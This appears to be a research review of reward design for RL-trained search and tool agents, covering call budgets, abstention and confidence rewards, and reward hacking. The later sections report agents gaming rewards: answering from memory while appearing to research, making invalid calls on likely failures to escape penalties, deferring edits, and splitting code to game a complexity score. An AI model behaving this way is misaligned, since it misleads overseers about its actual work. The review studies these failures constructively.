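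### A fixed budget for each question

Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026) give some of the clearest recent figures on accuracy and tool calls together in *CARE-PO*. They first examined 221 rollouts by untrained Qwen3.5 models with 9 and 27 billion parameters on GAIA, the test of general assistant tasks. A language model judged that 68% of the calls could be removed without breaking the chain of evidence behind the answer. The share was similar for both models, so greater size alone did not reduce the waste.

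Their reward measures calls against a budget fixed before training. For each training question, a language model takes a known successful rollout and reduces it to the essential steps. The number of steps becomes the budget, and the facts those steps found become a checklist of evidence. The cost of a new rollout is:

u = calls ÷ budget + share of the evidence not found

A repeated call counts twice. The reward for a correct answer is then:

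1 + 0.5 × tanh(γ × (1 − u))

The tanh function keeps the reward between 0.5 and 1.5, and γ sets how quickly the reward falls as the cost rises. A wrong answer can earn partial credit for evidence, but it always earns less than a correct one.

Suppose the budget for the fragrance question is two calls and γ is 1. Two searches that find all the evidence give u = 1 and a reward of 1. A third search raises u to 1.5 and lowers the reward to 0.77. A correct guess without searching also has u = 1, because all the evidence is missing, so it gets the same reward as the two searches. Under OTC, that guess could get a higher reward than every rollout that searched.

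During training, Ye and colleagues add a "low" or "high" effort tag to most prompts and penalize each tool call more heavily when the tag is low. Users can then choose the effort level after training. The table shows each agent's accuracy on GAIA and its average number of calls, over three test runs.

| Model size | Untrained | OTC | CARE-PO, low effort | CARE-PO, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
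| 4 billion | 27.5%, 8.3 calls | 28.1%, 4.1 calls | 31.9%, 5.0 calls | 31.9%, 7.6 calls |
| 9 billion | 40.2%, 8.3 calls | 40.6%, 5.0 calls | 39.8%, 3.4 calls | 43.8%, 4.4 calls |
| 27 billion | 51.3%, 10.7 calls | 52.1%, 5.6 calls | 57.4%, 5.2 calls | 54.7%, 6.1 calls |

Both methods substantially reduced tool calls on this test without a clear loss of accuracy, and the model was larger than those in most of the controlled studies. Ye and colleagues used their own reimplementation of OTC, which performed roughly as originally reported.

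After step 300, the 27-billion-parameter OTC agent practically stopped using tools, averaging 0.01 calls per rollout, as OTC's moving standard would suggest. The scores in the table come from an earlier checkpoint. No CARE-PO agent collapsed like this, and neither did the smaller OTC agents. CARE-PO's fixed budget may not be the only reason for its stability, because it also adds a known successful rollout to every training group.

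The comparison doesn't include an agent trained on correctness alone, which might have made some of the same savings. At 9 billion parameters, the share of rollouts that hit the 20-call limit fell from 15.6% to 1.4% with low effort, which accounts for more than half of the saved calls. Nearly all the untrained model's rollouts that hit the limit gave wrong answers, so a correctness reward would also discourage them, much as the token cap may have done for the 0.8-billion-parameter agent.

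### Stopping when the answer is already right

In *AutoSearch*, Sun, Chong and colleagues (2026) found that the best number of searches depends on the model as well as the question, so one fixed budget may not suit every agent. They prompted Qwen2.5 models to make a fixed number of searches before answering. On Bamboogle's multi-hop questions, the 7-billion-parameter model did best with two searches and the 14-billion-parameter model with three, and both got worse with more. The 3-billion-parameter model was still improving at the largest number tested. On the single-hop questions of Natural Questions, the 14-billion-parameter model was close to its best after one search.

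Their reward therefore depends on the agent's own progress. After each search in training, the program prompts the agent for an interim answer and compares it with the reference answer. If the interim answer first becomes correct after search d, each search up to that point earns about 0.4 ÷ d − 0.05. Together these searches earn 0.4 − 0.05d, so reaching the answer in fewer searches earns slightly more. Each search after that point loses 0.1. If the agent never finds the answer, each search earns 0.025, which encourages it to keep looking.

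The full reward also scores format and scores the final answer by exact match. It adds a quality term for each search that improves the token F1 of the interim answer. The table shows averages over six question-answering datasets.

| Agent | Exact match | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion, Search-R1 | 32.9% | 1.52 |
| 3 billion, AutoSearch without efficiency term | 43.3% | 3.28 |
| 3 billion, AutoSearch | 44.3% | 1.36 |
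| 7 billion, Search-R1 | 46.8% | 2.36 |
| 7 billion, AutoSearch | 48.0% | 1.27 |

With a 3-billion-parameter model, the efficiency term cut searches by 59% and accuracy rose by one point. That gain is too small to mean much, but searches fell on all six datasets.

AutoSearch's ablation is weaker evidence against correctness-only rewards than it first appears. Without the efficiency term, the agent searched more than twice as often as Search-R1, which also has no efficiency term. The quality term probably caused the extra searches, because removing it noticeably reduced the number of searches. Much of the efficiency term's effect may therefore have been to offset searching that the quality term encouraged.

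The 7-billion-parameter comparison with Search-R1 is more useful for a team that currently rewards only the final answer. AutoSearch made 46% fewer searches and scored 1.2 points higher on average, although it scored one point lower on HotpotQA. The two rewards differ in several ways, so we can't attribute the gains to the efficiency term alone. Sun and colleagues also allowed only a few searches per question, so their results may not apply to web research with dozens of calls.

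### Savings and skipped checks

In the fragrance example, the agent already had the right answer when it searched for McComb's location, so skipping that search would have saved a call without changing the answer. But if the agent had read a page about the singer's childhood and settled on Kentwood, Louisiana, one more search could have corrected the mistake. In both cases the agent has a plausible answer and must decide whether to check it.

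During training, AutoSearch can determine whether another search is needed because its program has the reference answer. The finished agent doesn't have that answer, so it can rely only on what it learned about how often another search tends to help on similar questions. The training signal can also be wrong. If an interim answer is correct by luck, the program counts every later search as waste, including one that finds the first real evidence.

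Ye and colleagues examined which calls their 9-billion-parameter agent stopped making at low effort on GAIA. A language model classified 58% of these calls as repeats of earlier calls, 20% as bringing no new information, and 21% as necessary. Since the agent made 4.8 fewer calls per question, it dropped about one necessary call per question on average. Its accuracy still matched the untrained model's, so gains elsewhere must have offset any harm. Those gains may have come from far fewer rollouts running out of calls before answering.

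On the 37 questions that both agents answered correctly in every run, the trained agent made 57.5% fewer calls, so some of the savings clearly came without a loss of accuracy.

The same agent lost accuracy on shorter questions, where there was less waste to remove. At 9 billion parameters, both effort settings scored below the untrained model on all four multi-hop datasets. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, accuracy fell from 75.8% to 70.4% with high effort and to 63.2% with low effort. On Bamboogle, the low-effort agent averaged half a call per question, so it must have answered at least half the questions without a tool. It got about 43% right, compared with about 61% for the high-effort agent, which averaged 1.2 calls.

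OTC had similar trouble at the other two model sizes. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, it cut the 27-billion-parameter agent's calls from 6.8 to 2.1, but accuracy dropped from about 80% to 67%. With CARE-PO's low-effort setting, the agent made slightly more calls, 2.4, and accuracy stayed at about 81%. OTC's agent skipped more of the searches it needed, so the number of calls alone doesn't show whether an agent has cut only unnecessary ones.

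An agent that answers correctly from memory also gets the same accuracy score as one that finds a page supporting its answer. Skipping the search is probably worthwhile for a casual question, but it is a loss in a research report that needs sources, even when the answer is right.

How much checking is worthwhile therefore depends on the use, which is an argument for letting users choose the effort level. On GAIA, the 9-billion-parameter agent made one more call per question at the high setting than at the low setting and scored four points higher. At 27 billion parameters, the high setting made about one more call but scored almost three points lower. A team would therefore need to test both settings on its own tasks before assuming that extra calls improve accuracy.

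## Whether a wrong answer should score lower than no answer

An agent that has run out of useful searches can either guess or admit that it doesn't know. Suppose it has learned that "Curious" is Britney Spears's fragrance but not where she was born, and its best guess at her birthplace has a probability p of being right. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, guessing gets an average reward of p and "I don't know" gets 0, so guessing is the better choice even when p is 1%.

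If a wrong answer loses c points instead, the guess earns p − c × (1 − p) on average. This is above 0 only when:

p > c ÷ (1 + c)

With a penalty of c = 1 for a wrong answer, answering scores higher on average than not answering if the chance of being right is above 50%. With c = 3, the threshold is 75%. A guess with a 60% chance of being right earns an average of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 with c = 1 and 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 with c = 3. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) proposes matching the penalty to the use, for example 1 for homework help and 100 for medical diagnosis, where the threshold would be 99%.

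A designer can get the same thresholds by rewarding abstention. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores 0 and "I don't know" scores r, answering has the higher expected reward when the probability p of being right is above r. Because GRPO cancels shifts and changes of scale in the reward, scoring abstention 0.5 and errors 0 produces the same advantages as scoring abstention 0 and errors −1.

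The agent doesn't have to calculate p for this to work. If a group has k right and w wrong rollouts, GRPO gives abstention a negative advantage only if k is greater than c × w. When c is 1, right answers must outnumber wrong ones, which is the 50% threshold applied to the agent's answers to that question in the group.

### Three-valued rewards

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared a binary reward with one that gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. They trained two models with GRPO on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other datasets. The models had no search tool and answered either from memory alone or with retrieved passages provided. The table shows average results with passages.

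| Model and reward | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion, untrained | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Llama, binary | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Llama, three-valued | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |
| Qwen, 7 billion, untrained | 38.6% | 46.5% | 14.9% |
| Qwen, binary | 47.9% | 50.1% | 2.0% |
| Qwen, three-valued | 37.6% | 14.6% | 47.8% |

The three-valued reward cut errors by well over half, but accuracy was 8 to 10 points lower than with the binary reward. The Qwen model gave slightly fewer right answers than it had before training. On a set of hard questions that almost no method answered correctly, the Llama model trained with the three-valued reward abstained 84.5% of the time, while the one trained with the binary reward gave wrong answers to nearly all the questions.

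Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining while keeping +1 and −1 for right and wrong answers. These are the Llama model's results on CRAG, with the threshold each reward implies.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The model's behaviour changed in the direction the arithmetic predicts. The researchers prefer the middle setting, but they judge it by the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, which gives each outcome the same weight as the middle setting's reward does. If each abstention were worth half a point to the user, the +0.5 setting would score higher, at about 51.5 against 49.2.

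They also tried rewarding abstention only on questions that the untrained model had failed in all 256 attempts. This lowered the average score from 25.6 to 23.2. They suggest that the labels became outdated as the model improved.

### Scoring stated confidence

An agent can also give its best answer and say how sure it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, asked a model to state a confidence q between 0 and 1 with each answer. The reward subtracts the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting error, from the score for correctness:

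reward = correct − (q − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 or 0. A wrong answer such as "Houston" earns −0.81 with a stated confidence of 0.9 but only −0.01 with a confidence of 0.1. If the answer's true chance of being right is p and the stated confidence is q, the average reward is p² − (q − p)². The model therefore earns the most by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating that answer's true chance of being right.

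Not every scoring rule has the second property. With a logarithmic score, an answer given with an honest confidence of 50% would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence would earn 0.

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on multi-hop questions from HotpotQA. The model received eight paragraphs with each question and had no search tool. In training, they removed none, one or both of the two paragraphs needed for the answer. The table includes calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy among answers with similar confidence.

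| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on six other datasets | Calibration error on six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, plus a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The confidence term greatly improved calibration while barely reducing accuracy. Training a second model to judge the first one's answers achieved most of that improvement without changing the reward, but it required training and running two large models. On unfamiliar datasets, even the best version's stated confidence was off by about 21 percentage points.

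A three-valued reward fixes the confidence threshold for answering during training, whereas a confidence score lets users choose the threshold later, for instance by hiding answers with confidence below 75%. The score must be reliable for this to work, which may be harder to achieve when the agent does its own searching. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) finds that agents using search tools are severely overconfident and attributes this to noise in the retrieved text. It proposes training Search-R1-style agents with a confidence reward.

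### Search agents that admit failure

Yang, Zeng and Li (2026), in *EchoSpec*, tested whether search agents abstain when no search can succeed. They hid the passages that gave the answer and told the agents they could abstain. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model abstained on 47% of these questions before training. Within 100 steps of exact-match training, the share fell to between 3% and 14% in three runs.

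The lost habit of abstaining was not very precise to begin with. The models tested abstained only 5 to 10 percentage points more often when the evidence was missing than when it was available. Abstention also depended on the prompt. The released Search-R1 agent almost never abstained with its own prompt, but with one that allowed abstention, it abstained on 36.6% of questions when the evidence was missing and 30.2% when it was intact.

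*BAPO* rewards abstention only when the agent appears unable to answer. An "I don't know" earns 0.5 if none of the eight rollouts in its group is correct. Unlike the fixed labels in *TruthRL*, this test adjusts as the agent's ability changes.

*To Answer or to Abstain* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) presents AWA-RL, a method that sets a separate reward for abstaining on each question. The researchers first measure how often a version of the agent trained without abstention answers the question correctly. If that success rate is s, abstaining initially earns 1 − s^γ, where γ is a "courage" setting between 0 and 1. For a question with a 20% success rate, abstaining earns 0.8 when γ is 1 and about 0.28 when γ is 0.2. During training, this reward falls if the agent abstains more often than these estimates predict and rises if it abstains less often.

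The table compares training that rewards abstention with training that rewards only correctness. The last column gives a threshold for the harm of a wrong answer, as a fraction of the value of a right one. Above that threshold, the abstaining model is the better choice.

| Study | Right, without → with abstention reward | Wrong, without → with | Break-even cost of an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues, Llama, passages supplied | 52.2% → 44.4% | 47.7% → 18.8% | 0.27 |
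| Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 7-billion search agent after a cold start | 55.2% → 52.9% | 43.6% → 27.9% | 0.15 |
| *BAPO*, 7-billion search agent | 51.7% → 50.5% | 48.3% → 35.9% | 0.09 |

The search agents gave only one or two fewer right answers per hundred questions, and 12 to 16 fewer wrong ones. An abstention reward is therefore worthwhile even if an error does much less harm than a right answer does good. For AWA-RL, the table uses γ = 0.2, which its developers chose as the best of several settings. A fixed abstention reward of 0.2 gave 48.8% right and about 27% wrong after the same cold start, so setting the reward separately for each question kept accuracy about four points higher.

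### Abstaining and failing to finish

A reward function can penalize missing answers, as Xu and colleagues did to stop answer avoidance, and still reward abstention. A program can distinguish an explicit "I don't know" in the answer markers from a rollout that ends without an answer.

Yang and colleagues make this distinction in their reward. If the answer is available, abstaining earns 0, and anything other than a right answer or an explicit abstention loses 0.1. The table shows three rewards applied to the fragrance question, assuming the agent searched and retrieved the passage with the answer.

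| Outcome | Exact match | F1+, from Xu and colleagues | Reward from Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| "McComb, Mississippi" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Houston" | 0 | 0 | −0.1 |
| No answer | 0 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

F1+ discourages silence but gives the agent no incentive to say "I don't know" instead of guessing. The third reward discourages both silence and wrong answers.

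Researchers who measure abstention also need to distinguish explicit abstentions from rollouts that end without an answer. Yang and colleagues tested the released AWA-RL agent on 507 questions with missing evidence, and it never explicitly abstained. It guessed wrongly on 26.8%, hit a length limit on 13.6%, and requested a fifth search when the limit was four on the remaining 59.6%. If they had counted every rollout without an answer as an abstention, the abstention rate would have been 73% instead of zero. Raising the limit to eight searches increased explicit abstention only to about 0.5%.

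This conflicts with the 19% abstention rate that Zhang, Fan and colleagues report from their own tests. Neither paper explains the difference, which could come from the search setup, the questions or the released version of the agent.

### Whether agents give up too early

A common objection to rewarding abstention is that an agent could learn to abstain before it learns to search well, because "I don't know" takes one step, while a search takes several and may still fail. This happened when Zhang, Fan and colleagues trained an agent without a cold start and gave it a reward of only 0.05 for abstaining. It abstained on 99.9% of questions and answered none correctly. In *BAPO*, giving a 3-billion-parameter agent a reward of 0.5 for every abstention raised the abstention rate to 53.1%, and accuracy was 30.6%, compared with 44.8% for the full method.

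GRPO's rescaling is a likely cause of the first collapse, which the threshold alone doesn't explain. With a reward of 0.05 for abstaining, answering has the higher expected reward whenever the chance of success is above 5%, and the same model reached 49.3% accuracy when abstaining earned nothing. Early in training, many groups contain no right answers. Yang and colleagues proved that in such groups, the size of the reward gap between abstaining and answering wrongly cancels out. If one rollout in five abstains and the other four are wrong, the advantages are +2 for abstaining and −0.5 for each wrong answer, whether the gap is 0.05 or 3. Even a tiny reward for abstaining can therefore teach the agent to abstain before it has learned to find answers.

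In their experiments with a penalty of 0.1, standard GRPO raised abstention on answerable questions to 61–79% within 50 steps. Without the division by the standard deviation, the abstaining rollout in this example would get an advantage of only +0.08. In groups with some right answers, the size of the penalty still helps determine whether GRPO encourages abstention, so their claim that the division "erases" the penalty is true only of groups without a right answer.

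Designers have found several ways to prevent early abstention. A cold start helped Zhang, Fan and colleagues, whose agent abstained on only 24% of questions when they then trained it with a fixed abstention reward of 0.2. *BAPO* mostly withholds its abstention reward until accuracy stops improving. After that, it still withholds the reward on questions where the agent is trying many different answers. Removing both restrictions cut the 3-billion-parameter agent's accuracy from 44.8% to 37.8% and raised abstention from 16.8% to 35.2%.

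Yang and colleagues instead teach the agent to search before it abstains. Their cold-start data includes examples of abstention only if the agent searched at least three times. During reinforcement learning, they add a bonus for retrieving relevant passages. The bonus is the same whatever the agent then answers, and also if it abstains, so it doesn't change the threshold.

The resulting agent averaged 2.7 searches per question, slightly more than Search-R1's 2.5. When the researchers added eight paraphrased copies of a false answer to the collection, Search-R1 averaged only 1.9 searches, while their agent averaged 2.8. An agent can therefore learn to abstain without searching less.

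The penalty for wrong answers probably wasn't what made the agent search more. Without the cold start, an agent trained with the penalty found the passage it needed on 9.4% of the questions with eight false copies, compared with 15.9% for an agent trained on exact match.

Even a well-trained agent refuses some questions that it might have answered correctly. *BAPO* gave an agent rewarded only for correctness five attempts at each question that its own agents refused, and that agent answered about a quarter of them correctly at least once. Yang and colleagues found that Search-R1 correctly answered 22% of the questions that their 7-billion-parameter agent refused. At that rate, guessing would produce about 22 right answers for every 78 wrong ones, which is worthwhile only if the harm of a wrong answer is less than 0.28 times the benefit of a right one.

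## Which kind of reward is easier to game

An agent that correctly guesses "McComb, Mississippi" without finding the singer's birthplace earns the full exact-match reward, because the correctness check can't distinguish a lucky guess from a researched answer. An agent that searches for the same fragrance nine times because each search earns a bonus is exploiting a fault in an auxiliary term. Improving the correctness check doesn't fix a badly designed bonus, and a poor check stays poor even if every auxiliary term is removed.

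### Right answers without the evidence

Zhao, Ding and colleagues also examined what happened in training on the 3,321 questions whose supporting documents were missing. The agent trained on exact match alone answered 1,697 of them correctly at least once. If every rollout had failed, as expected without the documents, each group would have tied and the questions would probably have been harmless.

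| Rollouts for the question | Questions | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| All wrong | 1,624 | None, because the group ties |
| Some right, some wrong | 866 | GRPO reinforces the correct rollouts and penalizes the others |
| All right | 831 | None, because the group ties |

The 866 mixed groups came from almost 10% of the 9,000 training questions. In each group, GRPO made some searches more likely and others less likely, although none could have returned the missing documents. The researchers suspect the correct answers came largely from the model's memory. Some may have come from other pages that mentioned the same fact, so 866 is an upper limit on the number of groups in which memory or luck decided which answers were correct.

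Assigning credit to individual steps did not remove the problem. GiGPO had 890 mixed groups, IGPO had 698 and Tree-GRPO had 859, and all three methods also use the final answer. The remedy was to restore the documents or drop the questions, neither of which requires a new reward.

### Checking only the last links

Missing documents are a fault in the training data, but Zhang, Lv and colleagues found that a correctness reward can also encourage shortcuts when the evidence is available. They compared this reward with their own method, C-GRPO (Citation-aware GRPO), which reserves 0.3 of a correct answer's reward for cited evidence.

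Their training questions describe the answer through a long chain of clues. Suppose the fragrance question also said that the singer appeared on a certain children's television show and recorded a certain album. An agent could find a plausible singer from the fragrance alone, look up her birthplace and never check the other clues. This usually works, and exact match then gives the full reward. In the examples the researchers examined, the agent trained on correctness alone often settled on an answer from the last few links in the chain and left the rest unchecked.

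They also counted citations on BrowseComp questions that all the 30-billion-parameter agents solved within 64,000 tokens. The questions contained 10.1 facts on average.

| Agent | Pages cited | Facts supported by those pages | Supported facts linked to the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| After cold start | 3.8 | 6.2 | 4.5 |
| Then trained on correctness only | 3.5 | 5.3 | 4.0 |
| Then trained with C-GRPO | 4.3 | 6.6 | 5.2 |

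After training on correctness alone, the agent cited fewer pages and supported fewer facts than before. C-GRPO rewards both and, as expected, increased both, so this table alone can't show that the agent became better at research.

The accuracy figures are more informative. The table averages them across four web research tests. The researchers limited rollouts to 64,000 tokens during training, then tested the agents with limits of 64,000 and 128,000 tokens.

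| Agent | 4 billion, 64,000 tokens | 4 billion, 128,000 tokens | 30 billion, 64,000 tokens | 30 billion, 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After cold start | 22.8% | 30.3% | 29.3% | 37.6% |
| Correctness only | 27.8% | 28.7% | 35.6% | 37.0% |
| C-GRPO | 32.8% | 36.6% | 38.2% | 43.0% |

At the training limit, agents trained with the correctness reward scored 5 to 6 points higher than the cold start. With more space, they scored slightly lower than the cold start at both sizes. They had learned to answer quickly, which helps when space is short but leaves the extra space unused on hard questions.

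The limit may have encouraged this habit, because rollouts that exceeded it earned a reward of 0. But the C-GRPO agent was trained under the same limit. In both runs, the number of tool calls fell at first as the agents learned to finish in time. After that, it kept rising with C-GRPO, but with a reward for correctness alone it rose slightly and then fell again.

### Gaming the evidence term

An agent can also game an evidence term. It could cite dozens of pages in the hope that one supports each fact, so Zhang, Lv and colleagues count at most 20 citations. It could also collect true but irrelevant facts. For example, a question's answer might be McComb, Britney Spears's birthplace, and one of its clues might mention *The Mickey Mouse Club*, on which she appeared as a child. An agent could name Justin Timberlake, who was also on the show, cite a page about him and get credit for the clue,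 even though he has nothing to do with McComb. C-GRPO prevents this by requiring each fact to connect to the answer.

The researchers tested these safeguards on the 4-billion-parameter model. The table shows the average over the same four tests with 128,000 tokens.

| Reward | Average |
|---|---|
| Correctness only | 28.7% |
| C-GRPO | 36.6% |
| C-GRPO with the evidence weight raised from 0.3 to 0.5 | 32.4% |
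| C-GRPO without the check that the agent names each hidden person or thing | 34.3% |
| C-GRPO without the check that facts connect to the answer | 31.9% |
| C-GRPO with evidence credit for wrong answers too | 27.1% |

Without the connection check, the agent learned to collect isolated facts, and more than half of the gain over correctness alone disappeared. Rewarding wrong answers for evidence left the agent worse than one trained on correctness alone. Early in training, many groups contain few or no correct rollouts. If all five rollouts in a group are wrong and only one has good evidence, GRPO gives that rollout an advantage of +2, the same as it would give the only correct answer in a group.

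The term also depends on a language model to judge the evidence. In a manual review of 10 rollouts, the model judged 95.1% of the facts correctly. The sample is too small to show whether an agent could learn to exploit the model's mistakes.

### Piles of reasoning markers

Agents trained with a correctness reward can develop strange behaviour that earns them no extra reward. Xu and colleagues trained models using PPO with an exact-match reward, and prompted them to reason between special markers whenever they received new information. During training, the agent wrote more and more pairs of markers with little between them. Asked when the Jacksonville Jaguars last made the playoffs, it wrote separate blocks for the team's name, the words "last playoff appearance" and the year 2007 before it searched. It still found the right answer, 2017. After training collapsed, an agent asked about the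 first *Curious George* book repeated "1941" in block after block without answering.

Shortly before the collapse, the correlation between the number of markers in a rollout and its reward was 0.43, compared with −0.05 in a stable run. The researchers suggest that the algorithm reinforced the markers as if they had caused the success. If rewarded rollouts happen to contain more markers, training makes markers more likely, which leads to further reinforcement. The correlation fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, since a third factor could have raised both the number of markers and the reward.

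The reward had no auxiliary term for markers that could be removed, and the correctness check did not accept bad answers. The researchers instead changed the prompt so that it no longer asked for reasoning between markers. Training became more stable, and average accuracy rose from 40.3% to 42.2% at 7 billion parameters and from 28.9% to 29.7% at 3 billion.

The check in the *Curious George* example has a different flaw. The passage the agent retrieved gives 1941 as the publication date, but the reference answer is 1939. Exact match would have given 0 to an agent that reported the date in its source.

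### Tool calls whose results go unused

*Proof-of-Use* describes tool-call hacking, in which an agent earns the reward without relying on what its tools return. Code tools are less prone to this because an error or a wrong value is easy to see. With a search engine, an agent can call the tool, ignore the passages and answer from memory, and the rollout still looks as if the agent did research.

The paper looks for two signs of the problem. One is that the agent comes to rely on a single tool whatever the question. The researchers retrained DeepResearcher, an existing 7-billion-parameter agent, with a larger set of tools that included a knowledge graph. The retrained agent made 94.6% of its calls to web search and only 3.2% to the tool that reads web pages. This is weak evidence of hacking, because an agent can overuse one tool and still read everything that tool returns.

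The more direct sign of gaming is that the agent carries on as before when its tool results change. When the researchers replaced the text of a tool's response with the single word "content", DeepResearcher wrote that it had found the information and moved on to its next check. PoU, the paper's own agent, marked the response as unhelpful and tried another tool. The researchers say this contrast held across queries, but they print only one example and give no rates.

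One explanation for gaming is that training signals reward agents for calling tools rather than for using what the tools return. However, DeepResearcher's reward included no bonus for tool calls. It scored the answer and penalized invalid format, so a valid call only avoided a penalty. The main flaw was that the reward checked whether the answer was correct without checking where it came from.

PoU's reward tries to close this gap by testing whether the evidence matters. Each search result has an identifier. After every tool call, the agent must say whether the results helped and, if so, cite the ones it used. The reward then has three parts:

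- **Citation.** A step earns 1 if its verdict and citations are valid and consistent, and −1 otherwise. The score for the rollout is the average over its steps.
- **Sensitivity.** The program picks one validly cited step and changes the evidence. If the agent had called the results helpful, the program replaces the cited text with text on another topic and measures how far the probability of "helpful" falls. A drop from 0.9 to 0.2 earns 0.7, and no drop earns 0. If the agent had called the results unhelpful, the program inserts a relevant-looking passage and rewards a rise in that probability.
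- **Answer.** Early in training, this part mostly measures whether the cited evidence supports the answer. As the agent becomes more accurate, the weight shifts to whether the answer is correct.

The total is the average of the three, or −1 if the basic format is invalid.

A reward for citation alone would be easy to game, since an agent could cite any existing result. The sensitivity test makes this harder, but it measures the agent's verdict, not its answer. The inserted passage may also be false, so this part of the reward could train an agent to trust anything that sounds relevant.

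With the equal weights, a wrong answer can also rank above a correct one, which never happens with C-GRPO. Late in training, a wrong answer with perfect citations and a sensitivity score of 0.7 earns (1 + 0.7 + 0) ÷ 3, or about 0.57, while a correct answer from memory earns at most (0 + 0 + 1) ÷ 3, or 0.33.

Even so, PoU outperformed DeepResearcher when both had the same general tools. Across seven question-answering datasets, a language-model judge accepted an average of 67.4% of PoU's answers and 60.2% of DeepResearcher's. The gap in token F1 was smaller, at 57.2% against 52.6%. Adding a useless tool also lowered PoU's score less. On BioASQ, a biomedical test, PoU fell from 45.6 to 43.9, while the original DeepResearcher fell from 38.9 to 31.8.

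The reward may not account for all of this lead. PoU had a cold start on example rollouts written by GPT-5, while DeepResearcher learned from scratch. The cold start alone can't explain the result, because an agent with only that stage averaged 41.9% with the same judge. Removing the part of the reward that compares the answer with the evidence made training unstable, and it often collapsed later.

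### Why a bonus for each call needs a cap

A bonus for tool calls is an auxiliary term with a more obvious loophole, but a designer might still want one to keep the model using its tools. In *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins* (2025), Tencent's Youtu-Agent Team trained a 32-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems with a code interpreter. The model's first programs often failed because it forgot to import a module, used an undefined variable or didn't print the result. Without a bonus, it soon stopped writing code and reasoned in text instead.

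The SPEAR method gives a reward of 0.1 for each turn with a valid tool call, up to a maximum of 1. The outcome score is 1 for success and −1 for failure. The table, which omits a 0.1 bonus for valid format, shows why the maximum matters.

| Rollout | Reward without a cap | Reward with the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 1 call | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Correct, 10 calls | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Wrong, 10 calls | 0.0 | 0.0 |
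| Wrong, 30 calls | 2.0 | 0.0 |

The cap ensures that any correct rollout earns more than any wrong one. Without it, a failed rollout with more than 21 calls would earn more than a correct one with a single call. But an agent can still earn more by padding its rollouts with extra calls. A correct answer with ten calls earns almost twice as much as one with a single call, and among failed rollouts the number of calls may be the only thing that differs.

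SPEAR therefore also phases the bonus out. Its weight starts at 1, falls to 0.5 by step 100 and reaches 0 at step 200, by which time the model should know how to use the tool. In a test that kept the bonus at full strength, the model learned to call the interpreter but then made so many calls that it ran out of space before answering, and accuracy fell. SPEAR argues that the cap is needed to keep the bonus from outweighing the outcome, but this experiment tests only the phasing out.

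*LexiHorizon* multiplies the bonus by the answer score, which removes the reward for padding failed rollouts but still rewards padding correct ones. Penalizing tool calls can instead make the agent use its tools too little, as happened in ASTRA's precision-only run.

### Failures that never reached the score

A model can also game a reward through the rules about which rollouts count. Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, partly on how users respond to it. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor originally discarded examples with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could never receive a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by keeping those examples and counting them as failures.

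Discarding an example gives the discarded behaviour an advantage. On a task that the model usually fails, negative rewards make its valid attempts less likely. Discarded broken calls receive no such penalty, so they become more likely by comparison. The same loophole exists in principle whenever training leaves failed rollouts out of the loss, as the Tongyi team and SPEAR do with some overlong ones. It also resembles answer avoidance, in which agents stopped answering because the penalty for giving no answer was no greater than the penalty for a mistake.

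Jackson and colleagues describe a related problem with edits. Part of the reward depended on the code Composer changed, so it earned no penalty for code it didn't write. It began to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply until Cursor changed the reward. They also mention models that gamed an auxiliary measure, a complexity score, by splitting code into needlessly small functions. They give no figures for how often these problems occurred, but Cursor serves Composer to real users, so the problems aren't confined to small research agents.

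### Which fault is easier to notice

Auxiliary reward terms add loopholes, but a team that records correctness separately can often see an agent exploiting one, because the total reward rises while correctness stalls or falls. This happened when the agent with the permanent call bonus ran out of space.

A flaw in the correctness check is harder to notice because it inflates the score the team uses to measure progress. At 64,000 tokens, the correctness-only agents of Zhang, Lv and colleagues looked better than before training. The researchers saw the drawback only when they gave the agents more tokens or counted their citations. Another way to look for such flaws is to change what the tools return, as *Proof-of-Use* does, and this works with any training reward.

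Changing the task can help as much as changing the reward. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* tested 13 models on tool-based tasks with built-in shortcuts. Simple changes to the environment cut exploits by about 88% without reducing task success.

### Whether agents learn to seek reward

An agent can exploit a flawed reward without knowing that the reward exists. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of a game-playing program whose boat spun in circles because that scored points. He contrasts it with a coding model that considers faking a test result, reasons that a grader would probably catch it, and does the work properly. That model does what its designers wanted, but only because it expects a reward. Researchers call this reward-seeking, meaning that the model acts on its beliefs about what its grader rewards.

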